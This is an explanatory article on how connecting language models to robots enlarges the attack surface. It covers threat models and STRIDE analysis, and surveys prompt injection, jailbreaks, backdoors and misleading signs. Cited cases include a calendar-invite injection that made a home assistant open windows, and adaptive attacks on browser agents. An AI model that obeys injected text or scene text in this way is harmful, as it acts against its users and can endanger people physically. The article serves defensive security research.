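# How the attack surface grows when a language model controls a robot

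## Attack surfaces, language agents and robots run by language models

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce more text. Since about 2022, engineers have been connecting these models to robots so that a person can ask for something in ordinary words and the robot works out the steps. An LLM-controlled robot is one whose goals, plans or movements come wholly or partly from an LLM, or from a model built on one. The same models also work as software agents that have no body and read email, search the web and edit files. Attackers can interfere with both, and a new area of security research studies what changes for the attacker when the model's output moves wheels and grippers.

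Researchers usually describe the change in terms of the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an adversary can put data into a system, take data out of it or change its behaviour. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing body of work finds that adding a language model to a robot enlarges this surface. Whether it is fair to say that the model "multiplies" the surface depends first on what is being compared.

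A robot run by a language model can be compared with the same robot without the model, or with the same model without a robot. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the first comparison in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*. They observe that a conventional robot takes in structured goals, sensor readings and commands through fixed software interfaces, while a robot with a language model may also take in free-form instructions, words in the scene, web pages, stored memories and messages from other machines. The second comparison is the harder test of the claim that the attack surface grows, because a software agent already reads web pages and keeps memories. Only what the robot adds, such as a camera, an estimate of its own position and a set of motors, can count as growth.

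### One model, two jobs

A hypothetical company rents one model from a cloud provider and uses it in two places. In the office, the model runs an assistant that reads staff email, opens web pages, sends messages and books meetings. In the warehouse, it directs a wheeled robot that carries bins between the shelves and the packing tables. The robot has a camera on the front and a wireless link to the cloud.

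The office assistant is a standalone language agent, a language model that works only through software. The surrounding program gives the model one long text containing the company's standing rules, the employee's request and whatever the assistant has looked up so far. The model responds with an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a search of the inbox. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the job is finished. Much of that text comes from strangers, since anyone can send an email or publish a web page. If something goes wrong, the assistant may forward a confidential file or delete the wrong folder, which can be serious and hard to undo.

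The warehouse robot's loop has more stages. A supervisor types a request for the blue bin in bay 4. The camera supplies pictures, sensors measure how far the wheels have turned, and software combines these readings into a world state, which is the set of structured facts that a planner reasons from, such as where the bin is, where the robot is and whether the last move worked. The planner is the model that turns the instruction and a description of the scene into a sequence of robot actions. Another layer, which Huang and colleagues call the translation module, converts the plan into software calls, scripts or motor commands that the hardware can run. The wheels turn, the camera takes new pictures, and the planner uses the result to continue or correct its plan.

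Liu and colleagues write this loop in one line:

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

Here u is the user's task, m the conversation history and stored memory, and o the raw observation from the sensors. These inputs lead to the world state s, the model's internal reasoning h, the plan p and the executable action a. The action changes the robot's state r and then the state of its surroundings x, which supplies the next observation. Without r and x, and with search results in place of camera images, the same chain roughly describes the office assistant.

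The return path from x to o carries more information in newer models. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a reasoning model for robots that judges success or failure from raw video, rather than the snapshots earlier versions used, so it can catch a failure while the action is still under way. This improves reliability, but it also means that in many designs the same camera informs both the plan and the check on whether the plan worked, so an adversary who controls what the camera sees may be able to mislead both.

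### Entry points, trust boundaries and threat models

Suppose a customer types something into the delivery-notes box of an order, the planner treats it as an instruction, and a bin ends up at the wrong packing table. The notes box is the entry point, the first place where the adversary's influence enters the system. The mechanism is passing off a note as an instruction, and the effect is the misplaced bin. Between the entry point and the effect, the influence passes through a plan and a drive command.

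Liu and colleagues record attacks in this form, as a tuple ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩: the first boundary that the adversary compromises, the mechanism, the path through the rest of the system, and the final effect. They use "attack surface" for B₀ alone, so each of their surfaces is a kind of entry point in the vocabulary above. Any count of attacks by surface depends on recording the entry point separately from the effect. Most of the attacks that worry robot makers end in a wrong movement, so sorting them by effect would make the motors look like the weak spot. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the motor level is the entry point only where the adversary directly manipulates a trajectory, a motor command or the logic that halts the robot.

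The B in the tuple stands for a trust boundary, a line in a system's design where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. An outside email crosses a trust boundary when it enters the text that the office assistant's model reads. The warehouse robot has a similar boundary where order notes reach the planner, and a second where the planner's text becomes commands to the wheels. Bad text has no physical effect until it crosses the second boundary. A robot that turns pixels into facts, facts into plans and plans into motion has several of these boundaries in a row.

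Security engineers also need a threat model, which states who the adversary is, what they know, what they can reach and what they want. A defence that stops a visitor who can leave objects in an aisle but has no login may not stop a maintenance contractor who has the robot's passwords.

Huang and colleagues sort attackers by how much they know:

- A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's internal weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the robot's complete software interface.
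- A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, perhaps which language model does the planning and how other software calls it, but has no access to the motor controllers or the hardware safety filters.
- A black-box attacker knows nothing about the inside and can only give the system inputs and watch what it does.

They judge white-box attacks the most powerful but the least practical, because these usually require an insider or a complete leak. Black-box attacks are the most common and often weaker, since they rely heavily on trial and error. They see grey-box attackers, who can learn a good deal from public interfaces and reverse engineering, as a realistic and dangerous middle case.

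That ranking suits a rented cloud model, whose weights stay with the provider. It suits a robot with an openly published model less well, because an outsider can download the weights and then lacks only the details of the rest of the robot. The black-box attacker in this scheme also works only through voice or text commands, since the survey covers the language side of robots and leaves out attacks on low-level perception. Somebody standing in front of the warehouse robot's camera may know just as little about the model and still be able to attack it through the camera. Using a model to control a robot changes what an attacker can reach far more than how much the attacker knows.

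### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and backdoors

Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. For example, suppose a newsletter contains a line telling any AI that reads it to finish with a joke about the weather. An employee asks the office assistant for a summary, and it ends with a joke about rain that nobody at the company requested. The model receives the system's own rules and the material supplied by users or the surroundings as the same kind of input. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to the lack of strict isolation between the two.

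A jailbreak is an input that leads a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. For example, a user who coaxes a mild swear word out of a model trained never to swear has jailbroken it. The user is often the attacker in a jailbreak and often the victim of a prompt injection, although the terms overlap in practice and some writers treat them together. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is after forbidden text, but Huang and colleagues stress that a robot's output must also be a plan the robot can execute, which makes the attack harder.

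A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model before deployment and activates later with a chosen trigger. A tampered model might drive the warehouse robot normally for months, then make it trace one slow circle whenever a yellow umbrella comes into view. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because few testers would think to show the robot a yellow umbrella. Liu and colleagues classify backdoors by their entry point, the training process, even though the trigger appears long afterwards, in front of the camera.

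All three names describe mechanisms without specifying where an attack enters. Injected text, for example, can reach a robot from its user, a screen in the room, a retrieved document or another robot. Giving a language model a body can therefore enlarge the attack surface just by adding new entry points for existing mechanisms.

### Three ways to put a model in charge

Industrial arms of the 1980s and 1990s mostly followed fixed trajectories. According to Ma and colleagues, this predictability let engineers design and validate them systematically. Roboticists first used language models as planners, and SayCan, a 2022 system from Google, is the usual starting point. It combined a language model's knowledge of what a request involves with the robot's affordances, which are the actions its body can perform in its current surroundings. Without information about affordances, a model may propose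 a sensible step that the robot cannot take. SayCan itself has been superseded, but the simplest of the three designs now in use keeps its basic arrangement.

In that design, the planner calls skills from a fixed list that engineers prepare in advance. For a warehouse robot, the list might include driving to a bay, waiting and returning to the charger. The model chooses skills from the list and fills in details such as the bay number. A person or a checking program can read the plan before anything moves, and even an adversary with complete control of the model cannot make it call a skill that is not on the list. But a permitted skill can still be the wrong action, such as driving to bay 9 when the bin is in bay 4 or a colleague is kneeling in front of bay 9. Some planners also write new code instead of choosing from a list, which removes much of the protection.

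A vision-language model, or VLM, takes images and text and produces text. When a VLM does the planning, it receives the camera's images directly instead of a list of objects extracted by a separate program. The plan is still readable, but anything in the image, including writing, now reaches the planner. Google DeepMind (2025) presented Gemini Robotics-ER as a model that could handle perception, state estimation, spatial understanding, planning and code generation by itself, with two to three times the success rate of the general Gemini 2.0 model.

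The third design often removes the readable plan. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Liu and colleagues point out that s, h and p in the notation above may all be hidden inside the model. An inspector sees camera pictures going in and joint movements coming out, and may have no intermediate step at which to check whether the robot is about to do something foolish.

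Builders mix these designs freely. The imaginary warehouse robot, for example, combines a VLM that plans from the camera's pictures with a fixed list of driving skills. General-purpose language models have also begun to steer robots directly, without the specialised training that a VLA receives. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave the company's GPT-6 Astra model a cheap robot arm and brushes and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, with striking results after five attempts.

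*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports tests by the data company Toloka on a real two-armed robot. When Astra controlled the arms directly from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for a classical control program. When it chose among preset motions from their text descriptions, the arrangement that is easiest to inspect, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at the easier test. This is one company's experiment on one robot, the direct method needed adjustments for the model's slow responses, and each episode cost about $5. Still, if the pattern holds more widely, builders will have a commercial reason to abandon the fixed list of motions, which would also remove any security check that depends on reading the list.

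Robots of these kinds had reached factory floors by late 2026, mostly on trial. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced Google DeepMind's newest VLA on 10 November. In tests at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, a separate reasoning model managed the workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands of Apollo 2 humanoids, built by the American firm Apptronik. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the robots sorted loose metal brackets into containers with a 96% success rate, and describes the project as a proof of concept. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that Apptronik and the logistics company GXO are aiming for up to 1,000 Apollo robots in warehouses over four years if trials go well. General language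 models are catching up with specialist robot models. They hold the top two places in the robot-control index used in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), although most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested general language models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated 29-joint humanoid. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, fully succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Every model could walk the robot to its goal without moving a package on the way, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

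## Counting the entry points of an agent and of a robot

An engineer has to draw a system before counting the ways into it. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) diagrams a wheeled robot that uses a rented language model as its planner. Comparing this diagram with the office assistant shows which entry points the robot adds, and gives a rough test of whether "multiplies" is the right word.

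### One robot as a diagram

A data flow diagram shows the programs that handle data, the stores that hold it, the outside parties that supply or receive it, and the arrows along which it moves. In this diagram most of the arrows meet at an edge server, a computer that sits between the robot and the cloud. Five programs run on it:

- The user interface accepts the operator's request.
- The vision encoder turns camera images and sensor readings into a structured description of the scene.
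- The prompt builder puts the request, the scene description, the history of the job and the safety rules into one text.
- The interaction manager sends that text to the language model in the cloud and receives a plan.
- The orchestrator matches each step of the plan to a library of available skills and sends the commands to the robot by radio.

Nagaraja and colleagues draw one trust boundary around the edge server and another around the robot. Everything else lies outside both: the operator, a fixed camera that watches the workspace, external services that supply things like maps or weather reports, the physical surroundings, and the cloud model. The cloud model is the planner and makes the decisions, but the robot's owner rents it and has no control over its weights or training. The analysis therefore treats its plans as untrusted advice that may be unsafe even when nobody has attacked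 the model.

Data crosses these boundaries in six places.

| Crossing | What passes through it | Example of interference |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | Requests go in, status reports come out | Someone logs in with a stolen password |
| Model service | The prompt goes out, the plan comes back | Someone on the network replaces the plan |
| Fixed camera | Images of the workspace come in | A visitor leaves writing in view |
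| External services | Maps, weather and other reference data come in | A compromised service returns false information |
| Wireless link to the robot | Commands go out, status and sensor readings come back | Someone within radio range alters a command |
| Physical surroundings | The robot acts, and its sensors observe the result | A misleading sign or a false GPS signal |

A crossing counts as an attack's entry point only if the attack begins there. A harmful request typed at the user interface ends up as a command on the wireless link, but its entry point is the user interface.

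### Six kinds of threat

At each crossing, Nagaraja and colleagues work through STRIDE, a checklist that originated at Microsoft. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat:

- Spoofing is pretending to be someone or something else, as when a false video feed takes the place of the camera above an aisle.
- Tampering is changing data, such as the speed in a drive command.
- Repudiation is denying an action when no reliable record exists to settle the matter.
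- Information disclosure is letting data reach people who should not have it. A stolen camera feed, for example, reveals the layout of a building and who is in it.
- Denial of service is making something unavailable, for instance by jamming the robot's radio link.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining powers beyond those granted, as when a planner calls a skill that the current job does not authorise.

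Some of these threats apply only to some parts of the diagram. An attacker can change, read or block a message in transit, but the threat of denying a past action does not apply to a message. All six threats apply to a program. The analysis goes crossing by crossing instead of component by component, because assumptions about trust change at the crossings.

Repudiation is a threat at every crossing because nothing in the modelled system keeps a log that would reveal tampering. If the robot hit a shelf, investigators could not tell whether the cause was the operator's request, the model's plan, a sensor reading or an altered message. An office assistant with poor logs has the same problem, but with fewer possible causes to consider.

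The analysis also sorts threats into three families. Conventional cyber threats include stolen passwords, intercepted messages and floods of traffic, and the American non-profit MITRE lists them in a catalogue called ATT&CK. Adversarial threats are inputs designed to mislead machine learning, such as a pattern that causes vision software to mistake a barrier for open floor. MITRE lists these in a separate catalogue called ATLAS. Conversational threats, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, work through language, and the software-security foundation OWASP publishes a top-ten list of them.

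Different specialists usually handle these families, but Nagaraja and colleagues found that all three affect the same crossings. One example is the wireless link. An attacker can alter the commands sent over it or distort the sensor readings that come back, and text placed in front of the robot's camera also travels over it to the prompt builder. Encrypting every message on the link would not stop the attacker's text from reaching the planner intact.

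The researchers did this analysis on paper, without attacking a robot, and they name tests on a physical machine as a next step. Their diagram leaves out tampering with the model's training, groups of robots working together, and spoken commands.

### Three routes from an input to a movement

Nagaraja and colleagues trace three complete attack routes, each ending in an unsafe movement, because a list of crossings does not show how an attack gets from one crossing to the next.

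The shortest attack path starts at the user interface. An operator, or someone using an operator's account, submits a request containing a harmful instruction. The interface checks the form of the request but cannot detect its intent. The prompt builder adds the job history, the safety rules and the scene description, and the interaction manager sends the whole text to the cloud. If the model follows the harmful instruction instead of the safety rules, it returns a plan that takes the robot towards an obstacle or into a restricted area. The orchestrator looks up each step in the skill library and sends the commands.

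No component between the keyboard and the wheels independently checks whether the plan is safe. This is a design weakness because safety then depends entirely on the model's own safety training, which the attacker's instruction is meant to defeat. The attack still succeeds only if the instruction gets in, the model produces an unsafe plan, and the rest of the system lets that plan through, so preventing any one of these steps stops it.

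Another route is to place text in front of the fixed camera. The vision encoder includes the text in its description of the scene, the prompt builder copies that description into the prompt, and the model may then treat the text as an order. The weakness is the translation from pictures into language. A misleading image might cause an older robot's vision software to mistake one object for another, but here it can change the entire plan. Researchers have already tried this on robots, using printed signs.

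The last route bypasses the edge server. Some cloud models can query outside services directly while planning. If an attacker controls one of those services, its response can include an instruction along with the facts. The edge server receives only the finished plan, with no record of the query, so neither it nor the robot's owner can check what the service sent.

Each of these attacks can outlast a single job. If the attacker's text ends up in the session memory, the prompt builder will retrieve it for later plans without the attacker doing anything more.

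The analysis cites at least one published attack for each route. The system that the researchers drew lacks a safety check, but this does not show that robots in general lack one. A robot with speed limits and protective stops outside the model's control would halt many unsafe plans at the last step.

### The same diagram for an office assistant

Nagaraja and colleagues analyse only the robot, so the comparison with an office assistant is this reference's own. Three of the six crossings have a direct counterpart in the assistant. Employees type requests into a user interface, the surrounding program sends prompts to the same rented model, and the assistant reads email, web pages and calendars through external services. The other three have no real counterpart because the assistant has no camera watching a room, no radio link to a machine, and no physical surroundings that it acts on and then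 observes.

Two of the three attack routes therefore begin at places where the office assistant is as exposed as the robot. A harmful request can reach the assistant through the user interface, and a compromised service can mislead its model where the company can't see it. These two routes end in different places on the robot, but only the camera route begins at an entry point that the assistant doesn't have.

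Text inside an image can also become an instruction to a software agent, because many agents now work from screenshots and an email can have a picture attached. An office assistant receives the image as a file that someone sent or published, while a robot's camera takes in whatever is in front of it.

The robot has more entry points than the office assistant, and it can also move things. Some existing products differ in only one of these ways. Smart glasses can see a scene without moving anything in it, and a home assistant can operate devices without seeing the home.

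### A home assistant that operates devices

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked the early-2025 versions of Google's Gemini assistants. The assistants could read a user's email, calendar and shared files, and the mobile version could also control smart-home devices. Using only their own accounts and equipment, the researchers sent the user a calendar invitation with injected text in its title. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the invitation and then opened the apartment's windows. In other trials, it started the boiler or switched on the lights.

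The attacker needed an ordinary computer and the victim's email address. A victim whose calendar accepted invitations only from known senders would have been harder to reach, but the researchers point out that a spouse, a colleague or a former friend would count as a known sender.

The attack came in through external services that an office assistant also reads, not through a camera. Google had designed its assistant so that the calendar tool could not call the home-control tool, but one central model could call both. The injected text reached that model in the calendar tool's output, and the model then called the home-control tool.

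Nassi and colleagues rated 14 attacks for impact and likelihood, using a method adapted from a car-industry security standard. Three of the attacks can be compared fairly cleanly because they all began with a calendar invitation and received the top likelihood rating. The researchers rated deleting an event from the user's calendar a medium risk, starting the boiler a high risk, and opening the windows a critical risk. Connecting household devices to the assistant raised the risk without adding an entry point.

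However, the attacks with physical effects were not always the most serious. Of the four attacks rated critical, only the one on the windows was physical. The others were video streaming of the user, email theft, and a worm that could spread from one victim to the next. The researchers rated even the window attack critical for the loss of privacy, since someone could photograph the occupant, and they rated the danger of a burglary one step lower.

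Google received the findings in February 2025 and, before the researchers published them, added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. The researchers estimate that five safeguards together, including firmer separation between tools and a limit on how many tools the assistant can call in a row, would reduce the likelihood of these attacks from "very likely" to "unlikely". The risk from the windows would then fall from critical to medium, although a successful attack would do the same harm as before. The researchers recalculated these ratings without repeating the attacks.

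### Glasses that see but do not move

Smart glasses have the opposite combination. The wearer asks a question, a camera in the frame takes a picture, and a vision-language model answers. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the picture contains text someone has placed there to mislead the model. They considered wearers such as a visually impaired person who asks where the exit is or whether the path ahead is safe.

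The researchers printed the misleading text, placed it in real indoor settings and took more than 200 photographs with Meta smart glasses. They then tested 12 vision-language models on six tasks. For exit directions, an attack succeeded if the model pointed the wrong way without saying that its answer came from the printed text. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged the answers. The attack success rates therefore count wrong text answers, and nobody followed the directions.

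Distance affected the attack's success rate most. Qwen3-VL-235B, the most vulnerable model, gave the attacker's intended answer in 67% of trials with the notice one metre away and in 29% at two and a half metres. GPT-4o's rate fell from 26% to zero over the same range. Dim light and an oblique angle lowered the rates less.

In bright photographs taken within two metres, Qwen3-VL-235B failed every time on three of the six tasks, including exit directions and safety. Other models' results varied widely by task. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 never gave the wrong exit direction, but both misjudged the safety of the path in 62% of trials. An average over all six tasks would hide this difference, which matters because a navigation aid may need to answer both questions on the same walk.

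Li and colleagues also built a filter that finds text in the image, scores how much it resembles a hostile instruction and blurs the suspicious parts. It cut Qwen3-VL-235B's three 100% rates to between 12% and 15%. Too much blurring would also remove signs that the wearer needs. The researchers call the filter a prototype and say that their settings were fairly controlled and their notices fairly obvious. Most of the models are at least a generation old, so the exact percentages may be out of date. The effect of distance should last longer, since any camera has to be close enough to make out the letters.

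The glasses example shows that a camera adds an entry point even when the attacker has no account, no network access and no idea what the wearer will ask. A sighted wearer who hears that the path is flat can still notice the stairs, but a robot may act on the answer without that check.

### Adding and multiplying

This illustrative count compares the four systems by their inflows and effects. Inflows are entry points for outside data. Effects are either digital (such as an answer, a message or a deleted file) or physical.

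| System | Inflows | Kinds of effect | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 3: user, model service, external services | 1: digital | 3 |
| Home assistant | 3: the same | 2: digital and physical | 6 |
| Smart glasses | 4: the same plus a camera | 1: digital | 4 |
| Robot in the diagram | 6: the same three plus fixed camera, wireless link, surroundings | 2: digital and physical | 12 |

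The robot has twice as many inflows as the office assistant and twice as many kinds of effect, which makes four times as many combinations. Those 12 break down as follows:

- 3 link the familiar inflows to digital effects, as in the office assistant.
- 3 link the familiar inflows to physical effects, as in the home assistant.
- 3 link the robot's new inflows to digital effects. For example, Nagaraja and colleagues warn that input through the fixed camera could lead the model to disclose the safety rules in its prompt.
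- 3 link the new inflows to physical effects, as when writing in an aisle changes where the robot drives.

If the last group were closed, nine combinations would remain, and the robot would simply add new inflows and new effects. "Multiplies" is accurate only to the extent that the new inflows can also cause movement. The analysis of the robot gives reasons to think they can, at least in a design with no independent safety check.

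The count of 12 is an upper limit. The number of separate, open routes is smaller, partly because the inflows overlap. For example, a single notice may be visible to both the fixed camera and the robot's own camera, and the robot's picture travels back over the wireless link. That notice accounts for six of the 12 combinations but gives the attacker only two outcomes to aim for, one digital and one physical.

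Good design also closes some routes. Protecting messages against tampering stops an outsider from rewriting a drive command, and a confirmation request may stop a planner that has already accepted a bad instruction. The product includes every combination, even those that a defense blocks.

The count also depends on how the diagram is drawn. Nagaraja and colleagues note that running the language model on the robot would merge the crossing to the model service with the wireless link. The total would fall even if the camera and the model stayed the same. They also say that spoken commands would fit into the existing crossings. A builder could therefore add a microphone, which is a new entry point, and the diagram would still show six crossings.

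The office assistant's total depends just as much on how finely the entry points are counted. Its single crossing for external services includes invitations, emails and shared documents, which Nassi and colleagues used as three separate sources. A more detailed count would raise the assistant's total too, and could easily shrink the fourfold difference.

### Damage and effort

Security researchers ran into this problem long before robots had language models. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, call simple counting "misleading", because it assumes that every way in matters equally. They give each one a weight instead:

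contribution = damage potential ÷ effort

Damage potential is the harm that an attacker could do by using that way in. Effort is the work needed to gain the access it requires. The method covers three kinds of resource: the routines in a program that exchange data with the outside, the channels that connect it to other systems, and the stored data, such as files, that outsiders can also reach. Adding up the contributions within each kind gives three totals:

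attack surface = (Σ routines, Σ channels, Σ stored data)

In one example from the paper, a routine that runs with full administrator rights has a damage potential of 5. If anyone can use it without logging in, the effort is 1 and the routine contributes 5. If the attacker first needs an ordinary user's login, the effort is 3 and the contribution drops to a third of that, about 1.7.

The weights are a matter of judgement, and changing them can change which system has the larger attack surface. Manadhata and colleagues compared two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, each with a little over 100 entry and exit points. With one set of weights, Wu-FTPD had the larger attack surface for routines, by 445 to 350. With another set, which gave more weight to differences in privilege, ProFTPD had the larger one, by 1,785 to 1,672. Both sets ranked the levels of privilege and access in the same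 order and differed only in the size of the gaps between levels.

*An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) presented the idea in a software-engineering journal. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* still builds on the ratio, adds public records of known vulnerabilities, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1.

Neither the ratio nor the count shows how much larger a robot's attack surface is than an office assistant's. Manadhata and colleagues designed their measure to compare similar systems, such as two mail servers or two versions of the same program. Mobility Engineering's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System* summarises a related proof that a larger surface leads to more potential attacks, but only "with respect to the same attacker". An assistant that reads email from anyone and a robot in a locked building face different attackers.

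The ratio is more useful for ranking the entry points of a single robot. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a wrong movement does three times as much damage as a wrong email, and that placing a notice in front of a robot takes six times as much effort as sending a message:

- An inbox that can cause only wrong emails scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1.
- A camera that can cause wrong movements scores 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5.
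- An order-notes box that anyone can fill in online, and that can also cause wrong movements, scores 3 ÷ 1 = 3.

With these numbers, the camera scores lowest, although it is the robot's most obvious new entry point. The highest score goes to an ordinary text box, which now controls a machine on wheels. The ranking changes if the robot makes deliveries on a public pavement, where leaving a notice for the camera to read may take no more effort than sending a message. The camera would then also score 3.

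### Remote and nearby attackers

Much of that effort depends on whether the attacker has to be nearby. The robot's three new crossings mostly require this, since the attacker has to put an object where a camera will see it, come within range of the radio link, or interfere with the sensors. There are exceptions, such as a fixed camera whose video passes through a network that an outsider has already broken into. The three crossings that the robot shares with the office assistant are generally reachable remotely.

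The remote group can be large for agents that browse the web, since Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document and advertisement as a possible route into such an agent. Anthropic adds in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that one piece of hostile text on a public page can affect any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. By contrast, a notice in a warehouse aisle can affect only the robots that pass it.

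Ordinary websites already contain injected instructions. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected examples that a working browser agent had encountered between September 2025 and September 2026, and built 32,187 test pages from them. When they ran seven models on a sample of 1,024 tasks, the unaltered instructions succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks.

When an automated attacker could revise the text after each failure, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five models. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports average success rates of about 92% for attacks that adapt to the agent's defences.

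Anthropic's own tests gave much lower figures for its recent models. Professional testers made ten attempts in each of 129 browser environments, which were set up so that the agent would always see the hostile text. Without added safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 when it reasoned before answering, compared with 31.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attempt succeeded against Opus 5.

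These studies count successful attacks differently, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Chen and colleagues count a task as lost if any of up to 64 attempts works, while Anthropic's 3.7% is the share of single attempts that succeeded. Counted the first way, Anthropic's rate rises to about 9%, because at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments. The tasks and safeguards also differed. Both studies suggest that an attacker who can keep trying is much more dangerous than one who tries once.

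An attacker on the web can test a new version of a page in seconds, whereas someone who keeps rearranging notices in a warehouse will probably attract attention. But the second attacker can do much of the trial and error elsewhere. Li and colleagues tested their wording on digital images before they printed anything, and an attacker with a similar model could do the same. The final attempt still depends on the distance, the angle, and whether the robot comes past.

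In the browser tests, some models were also considerably harder to manipulate into acting than into giving a wrong answer. The adaptive attacks of Chen and colleagues succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 81% of tasks where the goal was to alter an answer, but on 29% of those where the agent had to change something, such as a file or a message. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 41% and 8%. The gap was much narrower for most of the other models, and none of the tests involved physical movement. For some models, then, the success rate for altering answers is a poor estimate of the rate for causing actions.

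A robot that reads web pages or customer notes faces attackers who can be anywhere, as well as those who can get near the robot, its network or its operators' accounts. Removing the web pages and notes from the planner's prompt would shut out many of the first group and leave mainly the second, but it would also remove some of the information that makes a language model useful as a planner, such as a customer's note that a parcel is fragile.

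## Signs and other scene text that a robot may take as orders

Semantic authority is the power a system gives a piece of information to change its goals or actions, as distinct from informing them. A customer's note can reasonably have some authority over how a warehouse robot drives, but none over where it goes. The robot should drive gently if a note says the parcel is fragile, but ignore a note on the same order that redirects it to the back gate.

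A robot's camera captures text on walls, boxes and screens with no record of who wrote it. Physical prompt injection is prompt injection through words or symbols in the real scene the camera sees. A filter for hostile language is a weak defence, because a polite sentence can still override the user's goal. Liu and colleagues argue that a robot must determine what a piece of scene text means, what the text may modify, which skills it may trigger, and whether it can alter the safety rules.

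### Text read correctly and images read wrongly

Suppose someone tapes a sign to a shelf directing all bins to bay 9. The model reads the sign correctly, and the robot takes its bin to bay 9 instead of the packing table. Now suppose someone covers the number on bay 4 with a printed pattern that vision software mistakes for a 9. The robot again takes its bin to the wrong place, but this time because the software has misidentified the bay.

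Liu and colleagues assign these attacks to different entry points because the remedies differ. Defending against the sheet of paper requires control over what may give the robot orders, while defending against the pattern, as with other sensor attacks, requires perception that stays accurate under interference. Better perception doesn't prevent the sheet-of-paper attack and may make it more effective. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) found that misleading signs transferred to new scenes better on GPT-4o than on a smaller model, which they attributed to GPT-4o's better reading ability.

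Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tried both kinds of attack on software that edits pictures on request. With full access to one model's weights, they computed faint noise that made the model follow the attacker's plan in 94% of cases. JPEG compression cut that to under 4%, but it would leave a printed sign legible. Their own defence against misleading signs let through between 34% and 56% of the noise attacks. The noise also worked poorly on other models, with at most 14% success on one and about 1% on GPT-4o, whereas any model that can read is a possible target for a misleading sign.

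### Why a robot cannot ignore what it reads

The case for treating scene text as a problem of its own rests on three premises:

1. A robot in an unfamiliar place has to read its surroundings.
2. Some of that text ought to change what the robot does.
3. Anyone who is present can put up text.

If all three premises hold, a robot can neither dismiss scene text as data nor obey all of it. But web agents also read text from strangers, so each premise needs checking against web agents too.

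In *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans*, Chandaka, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent a robot to find numbered rooms in two unfamiliar university buildings, with 15 minutes for each attempt. It found the room in 7 of 12 trials when it could read directional signs and ask people the way, and in 1 of 12 when it could do neither. In a simulated hospital the gap was much smaller, at 8 of 14 against 6 of 14. The comparison removed signs and conversation together, so it does not show how much the signs alone contributed. Even without either, the robot had to read door labels to know that it had arrived. A robot that shuttles between known bays by scanning barcodes could manage without signs, but nearly all web agents have to read, since text is most of what they work with.

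A "road closed" sign is the standard example of text that should change behaviour. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) describes a legged robot that interprets signs to avoid danger. The robot covered a 10.1 km Alpine trail, operating on its own about 97% of the time. Its vision-language model labels what is in view and gives each label a risk value, and separately trained software uses those values to choose a path towards the goal. A misleading sign might make dangerous ground look safe, but this design gives the model no way to set a new destination. Web text should change behaviour too. The office assistant, for example, should look elsewhere if a shop's page lists an item as sold out.

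Putting up text where a robot can see it takes almost no effort. Few people can do this inside a locked warehouse, but text can still get in on the label of a parcel packed elsewhere. Publishing text on the web is even easier and reaches further.

All three premises therefore hold for web agents too, so they are not enough to establish that robots are special. Part of the remaining difference is provenance. An email arrives with an address and a web page with a domain name, and the program that fetches them can mark them as outside material before the model reads them. Those marks are imperfect, since a stranger can post a review on a reputable shop's site, but a sign on a wall has none. Chang and colleagues point out that genuine warnings and planted instructions reach the model as the same kind of pixels.

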